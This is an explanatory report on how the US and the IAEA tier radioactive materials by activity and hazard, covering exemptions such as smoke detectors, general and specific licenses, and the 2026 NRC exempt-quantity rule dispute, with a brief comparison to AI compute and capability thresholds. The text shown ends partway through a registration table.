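# Quantity-based tiers for radioactive materials, and what they show about compute and capability thresholds for AI

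## How radioactive material is measured and who regulates it

Radioactive materials are substances whose atoms break down on their own and give off radiation. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, factories to measure how full a closed tank is, and road crews to test the density of fresh asphalt. Many homes have a tiny amount in a smoke detector. Governments regulate these materials mainly by amount, usually with numerical thresholds that determine the owner's duties. In the United States, the owner of a smoke detector needs no license, the owner of an industrial gauge may need only to register it, and a hospital with a cobalt source for cancer therapy needs a license, physical security and an entry in a national tracking system.

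The range of amounts has mostly developed over the last seventy years or so. Until the 1950s, users could generally get only radionuclides of natural origin, chiefly radium-226, according to *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A radionuclide is a specific radioactive form of an element, and the number in its name is the total number of protons and neutrons in its nucleus. Reactors and accelerators have since made artificial radionuclides common, such as cobalt-60, cesium-137 and iridium-192.

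### Activity, half-life and dose

"Amount" here means activity, the number of atoms that decay each second. One becquerel (Bq) is one decay per second. The older unit, the curie (Ci), is still common in the United States and equals 37 billion becquerels. Because a becquerel is tiny, quantities are usually given in gigabecquerels (GBq, a billion) or terabecquerels (TBq, a trillion). A smoke detector holds about 37,000 Bq. A cobalt machine for cancer therapy typically holds about 150 TBq, about four billion times as much.

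Activity is a different thing from weight. It depends on how many atoms there are and how soon they decay:

A = N × ln 2 / T

where N is the number of radioactive atoms and T is the half-life, the time in which half of them decay. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.3 years and americium-241, the material in smoke detectors, one of about 430 years. So a gram of cobalt-60 has more than 300 times the activity of a gram of americium-241.

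Activity also falls with time. A source that starts at activity A₀ has A₀ × (1/2)^(t/T) left after time t, where T is its half-life. The 150 TBq cobalt source is down to 75 TBq after 5.3 years and to under 5 TBq after 27, which is still a lot of cobalt-60. Technetium-99m, which hospitals use for scans, has a half-life of six hours, so fifteen-sixteenths of it is gone within a day. For such short-lived materials, the IAEA guide lets the regulator decide case by case which moment's activity counts.

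Dose is the amount of radiation a body receives. One gray (Gy) is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The sievert (Sv) weights that energy for biological harm, because some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule than others. Alpha particles, for example, count twenty times as heavily as gamma rays. Americans also use the rem, and 1 Sv is 100 rem.

High doses cause deterministic effects, which are injuries such as burns and radiation sickness that appear only above a certain dose and get worse as the dose rises. Radiation sickness starts at around 1 Gy to the whole body over a short time. For cancer, regulators assume that the risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. This is known as the linear no-threshold model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reconsidered the model in 2026 and proposed to keep it, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.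 On July 1 the NRC (2026) also proposed to keep its dose limits, which are 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public and 50 for a worker, but to replace the long-standing rule that users keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable."

If the linear model is right, even the smallest sources carry some risk, so an exemption from licensing means a regulator has judged the risk too small to justify a license.

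### Why equal activities can differ in danger

The becquerel measures how many decays occur per second, but not the type or energy of the radiation they emit, so two sources with the same activity can differ greatly in danger. The IAEA's *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003), the technical basis for the 2005 guide, gives each radionuclide a D value, the activity that could cause severe deterministic effects if the source were not under control. The D value is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 2,000 TBq for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so by this measure cobalt-60 is more than 60,000 times as dangerous per becquerel.

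The type and energy of the radiation are part of the explanation. Each decay of cobalt-60 releases two energetic gamma rays, which pass through clothing and flesh and can injure someone who never touches the source. Each decay of tritium releases one beta particle, an electron with too little energy to get through the dead outer layer of the skin. Tritium can therefore do harm only from inside the body, where it mostly takes the form of water, which the body replaces within weeks.

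A material's behavior in the body also matters. Americium-241 emits mainly alpha particles, which a sheet of paper stops, so its external hazard is modest. In the lungs, though, those particles deposit all their energy in a small volume of tissue, and the americium can stay for years. Its D value is 0.06 TBq, close to cobalt's, even though cobalt is mainly an external hazard. The thyroid gathers iodine-131 from the blood, which makes the isotope useful against thyroid disease but also concentrates the dose in one small gland.

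This is why sensible rules use a table of limits in becquerels, one for each radionuclide, instead of a single limit for everything. Using the table requires knowing both the material and its activity. Labels and the manufacturer's papers normally give both, along with the date of measurement, so the user can calculate the remaining activity.

### Sealed and unsealed sources

A sealed source is radioactive material permanently enclosed in a capsule or bonded into a solid, with the capsule or solid strong enough to prevent leaks in normal use and foreseeable mishaps. As long as the source doesn't leak, the only hazard is radiation from outside the body, and distance, shielding and short working times reduce it. Most industrial sources are sealed, and so are those in cobalt therapy machines.

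Unsealed material is loose, usually a liquid, because its uses require it to be. Hospitals, for example, inject technetium-99m for scans and give iodine-131 by mouth as a treatment. Unsealed material can contaminate surfaces and be swallowed or inhaled, so the precautions are more like those in a chemistry laboratory. A sealed source that breaks is effectively unsealed, and a rule that classifies sources by activity has to allow for breakage. The IAEA designed its categories for sealed sources, but regulators can apply the same method to unsealed material with some care.

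### Who regulates in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the governing statute and covers three classes of material. Source material is natural uranium and thorium. Special nuclear material is mostly enriched uranium and plutonium, which are used in reactor fuel. Byproduct material includes nearly everything else relevant to this report, namely radionuclides produced in reactors and, since Congress widened the definition in 2005, in accelerators. The Act does not cover X-ray machines because they generate radiation electrically and contain no radioactive material.

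The NRC administers the Act, but most users deal with a state regulator instead. Under Section 274 a state can become an Agreement State by signing an agreement to take over licensing, inspection and enforcement for most radioactive materials within its borders. The NRC must first find the state's program adequate to protect health and compatible with its own, and it continues to review the program afterwards. In a proposed rule on materials licensing, the NRC (2026) put its own active specific licenses at about 2,700 and the licensees of the 40 Agreement States at about 20,000, which is nearly nine in ten of the total.

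Indiana has since become the 41st Agreement State. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh and Governor Mike Braun signed the agreement on September 24, 2026, and it took effect six days later, moving about 213 licenses to the state, according to Newsroom America's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). When Indiana applied in May, ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the NRC would keep about 20 licenses there, as well as authority over federal agencies. The NRC regulates nuclear power plants in every state.

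Which regulator a user answers to depends on where the work takes place and whether the user is a federal agency. In Indiana, for example, a veterans' hospital answers to the NRC, while a private hospital answers to the state. A company with a state license that takes a gauge into NRC territory has to file for reciprocity, which is recognition of its license by the other regulator. State rules can differ in detail from federal ones, and the descriptions of US law that follow refer to the NRC's version.

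### What the IAEA can and cannot require

The IAEA is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that has operated since 1957. It writes safety standards but does not license or fine hospitals. Its standards bind its own operations, and they bind states in any activity it assists. Otherwise, regulation is a national responsibility, and a standard has legal force in a country only if that country writes it into law or joins a convention with the same content.

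The agency's wording follows this division of labor. Its Safety Requirements use "shall" and its Safety Guides use "should." The source categories appear in a guide, so they are recommendations. The related Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources is also a set of recommendations. Under the Code, each state should keep a national register of at least its most dangerous sources, and exporting states should notify the importing state before they ship one.

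The categories are weak as law, but regulators have adopted them widely because they provide a ready-made scale and a common way to describe a source to other regulators. The NRC based its security rules for the most dangerous sources on them.

### Two ladders

A radioactive source in the United States therefore has a place on two scales, and it is easy to confuse them.

The NRC's tiers determine what permission a user needs. The lowest tier is an exemption, which lets a person hold certain products or amounts without a license. The next is a general license, which the regulation itself grants to anyone who meets its conditions. Holders don't apply individually, but some have to register. The highest is a specific license, which the regulator issues to a named applicant after reviewing an application.

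The IAEA ranks radioactive sources by how dangerous they are, from Category 1, the most dangerous, to Category 5. Being close to an unshielded Category 1 source for a few minutes to an hour would probably be fatal. For a Category 2 source, exposure for hours to days could be fatal. A Category 3 source could permanently injure someone who handled it for some hours. It could also kill someone who stayed near it for days or weeks, though this is unlikely. Category 4 sources are very unlikely to injure anyone permanently, and Category 5 sources cannot. The IAEA guide still calls for regulatory control of Category 5 sources because a careless user could receive more than the legal dose limit. The ranking does not account for later cancers or the cost of cleaning up a contaminated place.

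The table below places six items on both scales. For the last four, the typical activities and the categories come from the IAEA's 2003 document. That document does not list smoke detectors or exit signs, so their activities are round figures for common models, and their categories come from comparing those figures with the D values.

| Item | Radionuclide and typical activity | Permission the US user needs | IAEA category |
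|---|---|---|---|
| Household smoke detector | Americium-241, 37,000 Bq (1 millionth of a curie) | None (exempt) | 5 at most |
| Self-luminous exit sign | Tritium, 370 GBq (10 Ci) | General license | 5 |
| Portable soil moisture and density gauge | Cesium-137, 0.37 GBq (0.01 Ci), with americium-241/beryllium, 1.9 GBq (0.05 Ci) | Specific license | 4 |
| Fixed level gauge on a factory tank | Cesium-137, 190 GBq (5 Ci) | General license with registration, or specific license | 3 |
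| Industrial radiography camera, for inspecting welds | Iridium-192, 3.7 TBq (100 Ci) | Specific license | 2 |
| Cobalt machine for cancer therapy | Cobalt-60, 150 TBq (4,000 Ci) | Specific license | 1 |

The exit sign has ten million times the activity of the smoke detector but is still in the lowest category, because the radiation from tritium is so weak.

The fixed gauge has roughly eighty times the activity of the portable one and is one IAEA category higher, yet it can qualify for the lighter form of permission. This makes some sense, because a fixed gauge stays bolted to a tank inside a device whose design a regulator has already approved, while a portable gauge travels in a pickup truck and is small enough to lose or steal. Permission depends on the device and its use as well as on the hazard of the material inside, so nobody can infer a source's license type from its IAEA category,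 or the reverse.

Several of the US thresholds are changing. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to review and rewrite its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by November 23, 2026. By May 20, 2026, the NRC (2026) had finalized five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more, so anyone applying a threshold described here should check it against the current regulation.

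### Thresholds in AI rules

People who write rules for artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Most AI models pose little danger, a few might pose a great deal, and no regulator can examine every one closely, so the heavier duties apply only to models past a stated line. A compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, passes a stated number. A capability threshold is a rule or commitment that applies once a model can do a stated dangerous thing, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or once its developer expects it will be able to.

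## Deciding what needs no license: smoke detectors and other exempt products

Exempt items are at the bottom of the US licensing scale, and their owners file no paperwork. Owners can put worn-out items in the household trash, because the exemption also lifts the NRC's disposal rules. Part 30 of the NRC's regulations, which governs byproduct material, gives five main ways for an item to qualify as exempt. Anyone can check an item against them in order and stop at the first that fits.

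| Section | What it exempts | What sets the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.14 | Very dilute material | Activity per gram or milliliter, for each radionuclide | Blue topaz colored in a reactor |
| 30.15 | Listed products | Activity per item, for each product and radionuclide | Watches, household smoke detectors |
| 30.18 | Small quantities | Activity, for each radionuclide | Test sources in school laboratories |
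| 30.19 | Self-luminous products | Doses that the maker has to estimate | Tritium-lit gun sights |
| 30.20 | Gas and aerosol detectors | Doses that the maker has to estimate | Smoke detectors that fall outside 30.15 |

### Exempt concentrations

Section 30.14 exempts material so dilute that its radioactivity hardly matters. A table in section 30.70 gives a maximum concentration for each radionuclide, in microcuries per gram for solids and per milliliter for liquids and gases. A microcurie (µCi) is a millionth of a curie, or 37,000 Bq. For cobalt-60 in a solid, the limit is 0.0005 µCi per gram, or 18.5 decays per second per gram.

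Blue topaz is a familiar example of an exempt product. Much of it starts out colorless and turns blue under irradiation, and when this is done in a reactor, the neutrons leave traces of radioactivity in the stone. The first US distributor needs a license and has to hold the stones until their radioactivity has decayed below the limits, but the jeweler and the customer don't need a license.

Someone could evade a concentration limit by diluting the material, so the NRC requires a specific license to add byproduct material to a product meant for exempt users. To get one, the applicant must show that the material is unlikely to become concentrated again, that a lower concentration would not work, and that the product is unlikely to end up in food, cosmetics or drugs.

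### Listed products

Section 30.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Certain items containing byproduct material*, lists products, with a separate limit for each. A watch may contain up to 25 millicuries of tritium. An electron tube may contain up to 5 microcuries of cesium-137 but only 1 microcurie of cobalt-60, and the radiation level one centimeter from its surface is also capped.

Some entries have a cutoff date. A watch with up to 1 µCi of radium-226 is exempt only if it is intact and was made before November 30, 2007. Owners can keep their old watches, but no one can use the exemption to sell new ones.

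Each limit is set for a particular product and doesn't apply to others. The tritium exit sign described earlier contains about 400 times as much tritium as a watch is allowed to, and its owner needs a general license. The radiation from both is equally weak, but a broken exit sign can release far more tritium into a room.

### Exempt quantities

Section 30.18 lets anyone hold byproduct material without a license, regardless of the product, in individual quantities up to the values in section 30.71, known as Schedule B. The value is 1,000 µCi for tritium, 100 µCi for carbon-14, 10 µCi for cesium-137 and 1 µCi for cobalt-60. Teachers use sources of this size to demonstrate radiation counters, and laboratories use them to check instruments.

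The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, drew up the original values in 1970. For each radionuclide, it calculated the amount a person would inhale in a year from air at the highest concentration then allowed for the public, and the amount that would produce a radiation level of 1 milliroentgen an hour at 10 centimeters. It then rounded the smaller of the two. For tritium, the allowed concentration was 2 × 10⁻⁷ µCi per milliliter, and the AEC assumed a person breathes 7.3 billion milliliters of air a year. Multiplying these gives 1,460 µCi, which the AEC rounded to 1,000 in the table.

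A radionuclide missing from the table has a default exempt quantity of 0.1 µCi, unless it emits alpha particles. Unlisted alpha emitters, including americium-241, have no exempt quantity.

For a mixture, the user adds up fractions:

A₁/L₁ + A₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

where each A is the activity of one radionuclide and each L is its limit. A source with 5 µCi of cesium-137 and 0.5 µCi of cobalt-60 comes to 5/10 + 0.5/1 = 1, so it is exactly one exempt quantity.

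Anyone who sells exempt quantities commercially still needs a specific license, may transfer no more than ten of them in one transaction, and must pack each one separately. The buyer may not put the material into food, drugs or products for sale.

### Self-luminous products and detectors

Sections 30.19 and 30.20 contain no activity limits. Users need no license for a self-luminous product with tritium, krypton-85 or promethium-147 if its maker holds the right one, which requires showing that doses will be low enough. The NRC excludes toys, adornments and products for "frivolous purposes," however small the dose, so a tritium necklace cannot qualify even though a tritium gun sight can. This exclusion depends on whether the use justifies any radiation exposure, which cannot be determined by measuring activity.

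Section 30.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Gas and aerosol detectors containing byproduct material*, works the same way for detectors that "protect health, safety, or property." The designer can choose the radionuclide and the amount, but the maker must then do the dose analysis and register the device with the regulator.

A few other exemptions are narrower. Section 30.21 covers capsules that patients swallow for a breath test for stomach bacteria. Each contains 1 µCi of carbon-14, the same activity as in a smoke detector. The NRC added a class for certain industrial devices when *Requirements for Distribution of Byproduct Material* (2012) redefined the categories of exempt devices.

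### What the maker has to show

In all five routes, the exemption does not cover the company that puts the radioactive material into the product or first distributes it in the United States. That company needs a specific license. The NRC issues these distribution licenses itself, even in Agreement States, because an exempt product can end up anywhere in the country once it is sold. Regulators can therefore examine a few manufacturers closely and leave millions of owners alone. Some people would like to copy this arrangement for AI.

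The evidence a maker must provide depends on the route to exemption. The NRC already judged the doses from listed products when it wrote the list, so their makers mainly have to show, with design details and prototype tests, that the material will stay contained under the most severe conditions likely in normal use and handling.

The maker of a self-luminous product or detector has to estimate doses to the people most exposed, both under normal conditions and when something fails. The criteria for detectors are in sections 32.26 to 32.28, and those for self-luminous products are in sections 32.22 to 32.24. The whole-body limits are as follows.

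| Situation | Self-luminous product | Gas or aerosol detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use and disposal of one unit | 1 millirem a year | 5 millirem a year |
| Normal handling of many units in a shop or warehouse | 10 millirem a year | 5 millirem a year |
| Failure: the chance of a higher dose must be "low" | 500 millirem | 500 millirem |
| Failure: the chance of a higher dose must be "negligible" | 15,000 millirem (15 rem) | 15,000 millirem (15 rem) |

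The hands, the skin and single organs have separate, higher limits. For detectors in normal use, the limit is 75 millirem a year for the hands and 15 millirem a year for most internal organs.

The NRC roughly defines "low" as at most one such failure a year for every 10,000 units distributed, and "negligible" as at most one for every million. Between the two failure rows, the dose rises thirtyfold while the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold. A rule based only on the average dose would require only a thirtyfold drop in frequency. The NRC's rule is stricter about large doses, even though 15 rem to the whole body is well below the level at which radiation sickness starts.

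These criteria also cover the risks of keeping many units in one place, such as a warehouse fire. The maker has to consider the number likely to accumulate during distribution, installation and servicing. A limit on the activity of a single unit would not account for this accumulation.

### The household smoke detector

The ionization smoke detector began as a failed gas sensor. In the late 1930s, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors*, the Swiss physicist Walter Jaeger was trying to detect poison gas. His device didn't respond to small amounts of gas, but the meter moved when he lit a cigarette.

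In a modern detector, alpha particles from americium-241 knock electrons off air molecules in a small chamber. The charged particles drift to two plates and produce a small, steady current. Smoke entering the chamber interrupts the current and sets off the alarm.

The AEC granted the first license to distribute such detectors in 1963, mainly for factories, public buildings and warehouses. In 1969 it let homeowners use them without a license, under the general exemption for gas and aerosol detectors that is now section 30.20. The NRC later listed ordinary household models separately in section 30.15, so a maker of a standard design no longer has to repeat the full dose analysis.

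The entry covers only ionization chamber smoke detectors that contain no more than 1 µCi of americium-241, hold it in a foil, and are designed to protect life and property from fire. A detector with 2 µCi would exceed this limit but could still qualify under section 30.20 if its maker showed that the doses were acceptable. A vial with 1 µCi of americium in solution would not qualify under either provision.

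A 2001 NRC study put the dose to people with two smoke detectors at home at under 0.002 millirem a year, less than 1/2,500 of the normal-use limit for a single detector. Americans get around 50 millirem a year from space and the ground alone, so they receive 0.002 millirem from those sources in about 20 minutes. The NRC's backgrounder must therefore be wrong to compare the detector dose with about 12 hours of natural background radiation on the East Coast.

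Misuse can give larger doses, though they are still small unless the material gets into the body. The same study considered a teacher who kept a bare detector source for classroom demonstrations. Storing it in the classroom would add 0.009 millirem a year, and handling it for ten hours a year would add another 0.001. Swallowing it would give a dose of about 600 millirem, which is six times the yearly limit for a member of the public but far too little to cause radiation sickness.

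Disposal was a separate question because nobody collects old detectors. A 1979 analysis found that Americans could safely put 10 million of them in the trash each year. Where data were missing, it used assumptions that overstated the risk.

### Why the form matters as well as the amount

Smoke detectors are exempt even though their activity can exceed the IAEA's general exemption value for americium-241. The IAEA's Basic Safety Standards set such a value for each radionuclide, and a regulator can exempt material below it without considering the material's form. A detector at the US limit contains 37,000 Bq, nearly four times the americium-241 value of 10,000 Bq.

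Several thresholds apply to americium-241, and they are far apart.

| Activity of americium-241 | What the threshold is for |
|---|---|
| 37 Bq (0.001 µCi) | A container with this much needs a warning label in a licensed workplace |
| 1,850 Bq (0.05 µCi) | Counts as one exempt quantity, but only inside a radiation-measuring instrument |
| 10,000 Bq (0.27 µCi) | The IAEA's general exemption value |
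| 37,000 Bq (1 µCi) | The US limit for a household smoke detector |
| 60 billion Bq (1.6 Ci) | The IAEA's D value, the activity that could cause severe injury |

The lowest figure is more than a billion times smaller than the highest. The D value concerns severe injury soon after exposure, while the low values are meant to protect people who don't know they are handling anything radioactive from even a small added risk of cancer. The IAEA derived its general exemption values by modeling how people might handle, inhale or swallow a material and finding the activity that would give them about 1 millirem a year. The models allow for some of the material getting onto hands or into the air.

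A smoke detector's design makes that unlikely. The manufacturer sandwiches the americium between layers of metal, rolls it into a foil that does not corrode or crumble, and seals it in the chamber. The NRC estimates that a fire would release less than 0.1 percent of the source's radioactivity, or under 0.001 µCi. The NRC's yearly inhalation limit for a worker is about 0.006 µCi, so even someone who breathed in everything that escaped would stay below it. The same microcurie of americium would be a serious contamination problem without the foil.

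The IAEA standards allow for such products too. A regulator can exempt a device that exceeds the general exemption value if it has approved the design, the source is sealed so that nobody can touch it and nothing leaks, the dose rate 10 centimeters from the surface is at most 1 microsievert an hour, and there are suitable conditions for disposal.

US transport regulators also use exemption values that differ by radionuclide. The Research and Special Programs Administration, then part of the Department of Transportation, adopted them in 2004. Before that, a shipment counted as radioactive if its concentration exceeded 70 Bq per gram, whichever radionuclides it contained. Material can be exempt from the shipping rules but still require a license to possess, or the reverse, so a user has to check both sets of rules.

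### The ban on combining exempt quantities

An exempt quantity is safe because it is small, so Section 30.18 forbids combining exempt quantities "for purposes of producing an increased radiation level" if the total exceeds the Schedule B limit. The NRC added this rule in *Exemptions From Licensing, General Licenses, and Distribution of Byproduct Material* (2007), but it had already told companies in May 1999 that such bundling needed a license. The ban does not apply to devices already in use by May 3, 1999.

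Bundling exempt sources in one device is illegal because the AEC had worked out the limits for one quantity at a time. Many exempt sources side by side give off as much radiation as one large source, and a regulator would normally want to check a large source's shielding, label and disposal. If bundling were legal, a company could avoid that review by buying its source in small pieces.

The ban depends on purpose as well as on total activity. A school that keeps several test sources in a cabinet does not break the rule, because it has not combined them to get a stronger source. Ordinary users therefore don't have to keep a running inventory, but an inspector may have to ask what someone intended, which is harder to establish than activity in becquerels.

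The NRC makes one deliberate exception, for radiation-measuring instruments. Each may contain up to ten exempt quantities for its own calibration, as long as no single source exceeds one exempt quantity. The NRC can allow this because it knows the type of product and licenses the maker.

### The 2026 rule on exempt quantities

In 2026 the NRC moved to expand the exempt-quantity table as part of the rewrite required by Executive Order 14300. The White House office that reviews regulations received the rule, "Exemptions from Materials Licensing" (docket NRC-2025-1568), on August 10, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Current NRC Rulemakings with OIRA* (2026). The alliance, a nonprofit that supports advanced nuclear power, listed publication for September 28 in its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Comments were due by November 4.

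The NRC used a direct final rule, a procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to dispute. The agency publishes a finished rule with an effective date, and normally publishes an identical proposal at the same time. If no significant adverse comment arrives, the rule takes effect. If one does, the agency withdraws the rule and treats the comments as responses to the proposal. The NRC considers a comment significant and adverse if the commenter explains why the rule would be inappropriate, for instance by challenging its premise, or why it would not work without a change.

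The rule would exempt more radionuclides and raise some of the thresholds, according to a November 2026 press release from the Illinois Attorney General, who leads a group of states opposed to it. Protect Better's *"Below Regulatory Concern" On Steroids*, a campaign page by a coalition against the rule, gives the increase as from "about 60 to many hundreds of radionuclides." The figure of 60 is too low, since Schedule B already lists well over a hundred. "Many hundreds" is plausible if the NRC took the new values from its much longer table of labeling quantities, as the coalition also says.

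That table, Appendix C to Part 20, is meant to determine when a container in a licensed workplace needs a radioactive label. According to the derivation reproduced by FindLaw, the NRC took one-tenth of the strictest annual limit on intake for each radionuclide, rounded it to the nearest factor of ten, and kept the result between 0.001 and 1,000 µCi. The annual limit on intake, which comes from another appendix to Part 20, is the amount that, if taken into the body, would give a worker a dose of 5 rem, or 50 rem to a single organ.

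The strictest limit for americium-241 is 0.006 µCi, for inhalation. A tenth of that is 0.0006 µCi, which rounds to 0.001 µCi. If the NRC has adopted the labeling values, americium would get an exempt quantity for the first time, but it would be a thousandth of the amount in a smoke detector.

#### The argument over doses

The opponents' most striking number is 500 millirem, the dose they say "each exemption could give us." The website nuclear-news carried a version of the coalition's page in *STOP RADIATION BETRAYAL!* (2026), which contrasts that dose with the legal limit of 100 millirem a year for the public.

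The figure probably comes from the labeling table, since a tenth of 5 rem is 500 millirem. If so, it is the dose to someone who takes in an entire exempt quantity by inhaling or swallowing it, whichever is more harmful. Someone who keeps the source in a drawer would get far less. Comparing the figure with the yearly limit for the public is therefore misleading, because that limit applies to the doses people actually receive from a licensed facility.

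The figure is not new either. The AEC based its 1970 values partly on what a person would inhale in a year of breathing air at the public limits of the time, when the whole-body limit for the public was 500 millirem a year. Schedule B and the labeling table already have the same values for several common radionuclides, including tritium and carbon-14, so the change would make no difference for these.

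Still, the 500 millirem figure does not guarantee safety. Rounding can raise a value about threefold, the intake limits are for adult workers and not children, and the derivation leaves out radiation from a source outside the body. The NRC's failure criteria for products use the same 500 millirem, but product makers have to show that a higher dose would be rare. Nobody does such an analysis for a loose exempt quantity, which has no casing to test.

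#### The other objections

Protect Better makes the coalition's better argument when it objects that the NRC has not shown why a level suitable for labeling is also suitable for exemption. A labeling threshold determines which containers need a warning for trained workers in a building with a radiation safety program, while an exemption removes that program. The existing overlap between the two tables partly answers the objection, but only for the radionuclides that someone has already judged suitable for exemption at the labeling level.

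The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an American anti-nuclear group, made a related complaint, which Birkby (2026) passed on to British campaigners in *From the US*. The group says the NRC has not analyzed how much radioactivity the rule could release over time or how many cancers might follow. It names a few radionuclides, including plutonium, and counts nearly 800 others. Plutonium is a doubtful example because US law classes it as special nuclear material, and Part 30 covers only byproduct material.

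The attorneys general of Illinois and seven other states argue that more radioactive material could go out with general waste and build up in landfills. The ban on combining is meant to address the same weakness, but it would not help here because it applies to people who combine sources to get more radiation, and a landfill operator has no such purpose. The seriousness of the problem would depend on how many exempt quantities people buy and discard, which a limit per item cannot control.

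The NRC treated the change as noncontroversial, but the attorneys general accuse it of putting administrative convenience ahead of science. The projected savings are modest, at about $6 million over five years according to both Protect Better and Birkby. A small saving can still justify a change if the added risk is smaller, but showing that would require the kind of dose estimate that the opponents say is missing.

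The dispute's long history also makes it hard to see why the NRC expected no controversy. In 1990 the NRC adopted a policy called "below regulatory concern," under which it could have exempted practices that gave individuals up to about 10 millirem a year. Congress revoked the policy in 1992 after a public outcry. According to Protect Better, 14 states have laws against such exemptions.

#### Whether the rule took effect

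The NRC had received objections from several parties by the deadline. The eight attorneys general filed comments in the first week of November. Targeted News Service, which covers comments on federal rules, listed a November 4 letter in which New York urged the NRC to withdraw the exempt-quantity changes. It also listed a letter from a group called Michigan Against Atomic Waste, which asked the NRC to withdraw the whole direct final rule.

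On December 5, 2026, it was still unclear whether the rule had taken effect. The NRC's recent conduct suggests that it will withdraw at least part of the rule. On December 4 the agency withdrew a direct final rule on the AP1000 reactor design after an adverse comment on the companion proposal, according to EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule*.

The NRC could also withdraw only part of the rule, for example by dropping the new values for alpha emitters and keeping those for short-lived medical radionuclides. It issued *The Sunset Rule* (2025), which put conditional expiry dates on some of its regulations, as a direct final rule with the same provision for withdrawal after adverse comments. In January 2026 the NRC (2026) withdrew part of that rule and confirmed the rest.

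Withdrawal would not end the matter, since the NRC could answer the comments and issue an ordinary final rule later.

### The proposal to end transfer reports

A less noticed change would end the annual reports in which distributors of exempt products tell the NRC what they transferred. The NRC proposed this in *Modernizing NRC Regulations for Byproduct Material Use* (2026), published on May 18. *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives smoke detectors as an example of the products affected. Comments closed on July 2, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists the final rule for March 31, 2027.

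The case for dropping the reports is good for a product like the smoke detector. The dose from each unit is so small that another million in use would hardly affect anyone's health, and the distributor would still need a license.

But exempt owners don't register, so the NRC learns how many products are in circulation, and how much radioactive material they contain, mainly from distributors' reports. An analysis like the one from 1979, which found that 10 million discarded detectors a year were safe, needs an estimate of the number of products. If the NRC expands the exempt quantities and ends the reports at about the same time, it will know less about where exempt material goes while the amount of it grows.

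## General and specific licenses: what each requires and how to tell which applies

An item that fits none of the exemptions needs either a general or a specific license. A company has a general license as soon as it receives a suitable device, and the regulator relies on the device being safe for almost anyone to use. For a specific license, the regulator must also approve the user.

### Measuring and gauging devices

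Most of the NRC's general licenses are in Part 31 of its regulations, and the current text is online in eCFR's *General Domestic Licenses for Byproduct Material*. The main one, in section 31.5, covers devices that measure or control properties such as thickness, density, liquid level and chemical composition, as well as devices that produce light or ionize air. Examples include tank gauges, gas chromatographs, static eliminators and tritium exit signs. Businesses, institutions, government agencies and individuals in the course of their work can use this license, but hobbyists cannot.

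The AEC created this license in 1959. By 2000, about 40,000 general licensees had about 600,000 devices, according to the NRC's *Requirements for Certain Generally Licensed Industrial Devices Containing Byproduct Material*, the rule that set up the current registration system.

Section 31.5 sets no maximum activity. The limit for each model comes from the license of the company that sells it.

#### What the vendor has to show

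The vendor needs a specific license, and the regulator reviews the device before granting one. Section 32.51, in eCFR's *Generally Licensed Items*, requires the vendor to show that people with no training in radiation protection can operate the device safely. In ordinary use, the material must stay inside, and nobody should be likely to receive more than a tenth of a radiation worker's yearly limit, or 500 millirem for the whole body. In a fire or explosion, a whole-body dose above 15 rem must be unlikely.

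These limits are looser than those for exempt products. An exempt gas detector is allowed to give someone up to 5 millirem a year in normal use, a hundredth as much, and the chance that it gives anyone more than 15 rem must be negligible. The looser limits are a good reason for gauge owners to have duties when smoke detector owners have none.

The vendor's application also determines what the customer may do. Normally a licensed company installs and services the device. If the vendor wants customers to do this themselves, it must supply written instructions and dose estimates showing that an untrained person would still be unlikely to exceed the 500 millirem. A vendor that wants the device tested less often than every six months must justify the longer interval, for example with the temperatures and pressures that prototypes withstood or the record of similar devices.

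Before delivery, the vendor must give the buyer a copy of the general license, a list of jobs that only a specific licensee may do, and the disposal options with their estimated costs. It must also warn the buyer that the NRC's policy is to impose high penalties for improper disposal. A buyer who learns the cost of disposal only twenty years later may be tempted to leave the gauge in storage instead of disposing of it.

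Every quarter the vendor reports each transfer to the regulator, with the customer's address, a contact person, the serial number, the radionuclide and its activity. The regulator learns who the general licensees are mainly from these reports. The NRC has proposed to end the annual reports on exempt products but not these quarterly reports.

#### What the user has to do

The user must keep the labels on the device and follow the instructions on them. Every six months, or at the interval on the label, the user must arrange a test for leaks and a test of the shutter that blocks the radiation beam, and keep the results for at least three years. Devices that contain only tritium, or only a very small amount of other radioactive material, need no tests.

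If a leak test detects 0.005 µCi (185 Bq) or more, or if the shielding or shutter seems damaged, the user must stop using the device immediately and report to the NRC within 30 days. Only the manufacturer or another specific licensee may repair it.

Users may not abandon a device. They can transfer it to a company with a suitable specific license, such as the manufacturer or a waste collector, and must report the transfer within 30 days. They can transfer it to another general licensee only if it stays in use where it is, or if it is still in its shipping container at the place where that licensee will use it. A factory's new owner can therefore keep a gauge on a tank, but the old owner cannot sell it to a plant across town.

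The 2000 rule added two duties because devices were getting lost. Every general licensee must now appoint someone who knows the rules and has the authority to follow them. The NRC reasoned that if a device needs no routine tests, nobody has a regular reason to remember what it is, and the knowledge is lost when staff change. Licensees also may not keep an idle device for more than two years, unless they are holding it for future use and check every quarter that it is still there. The NRC had noticed that companies often kept old devices in storage to avoid paying for disposal.

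General licensees are exempt from most of the NRC's radiation protection rules, including those on worker training and dose monitoring, but they must still report a loss or theft.

### Which devices the user must register

Some generally licensed devices also need annual registration. The duty applies to any device with at least the following activity.

| Radionuclide | Registration level |
|---|---|
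| Cesium-137 | 10 millicuries (370 million Bq) |
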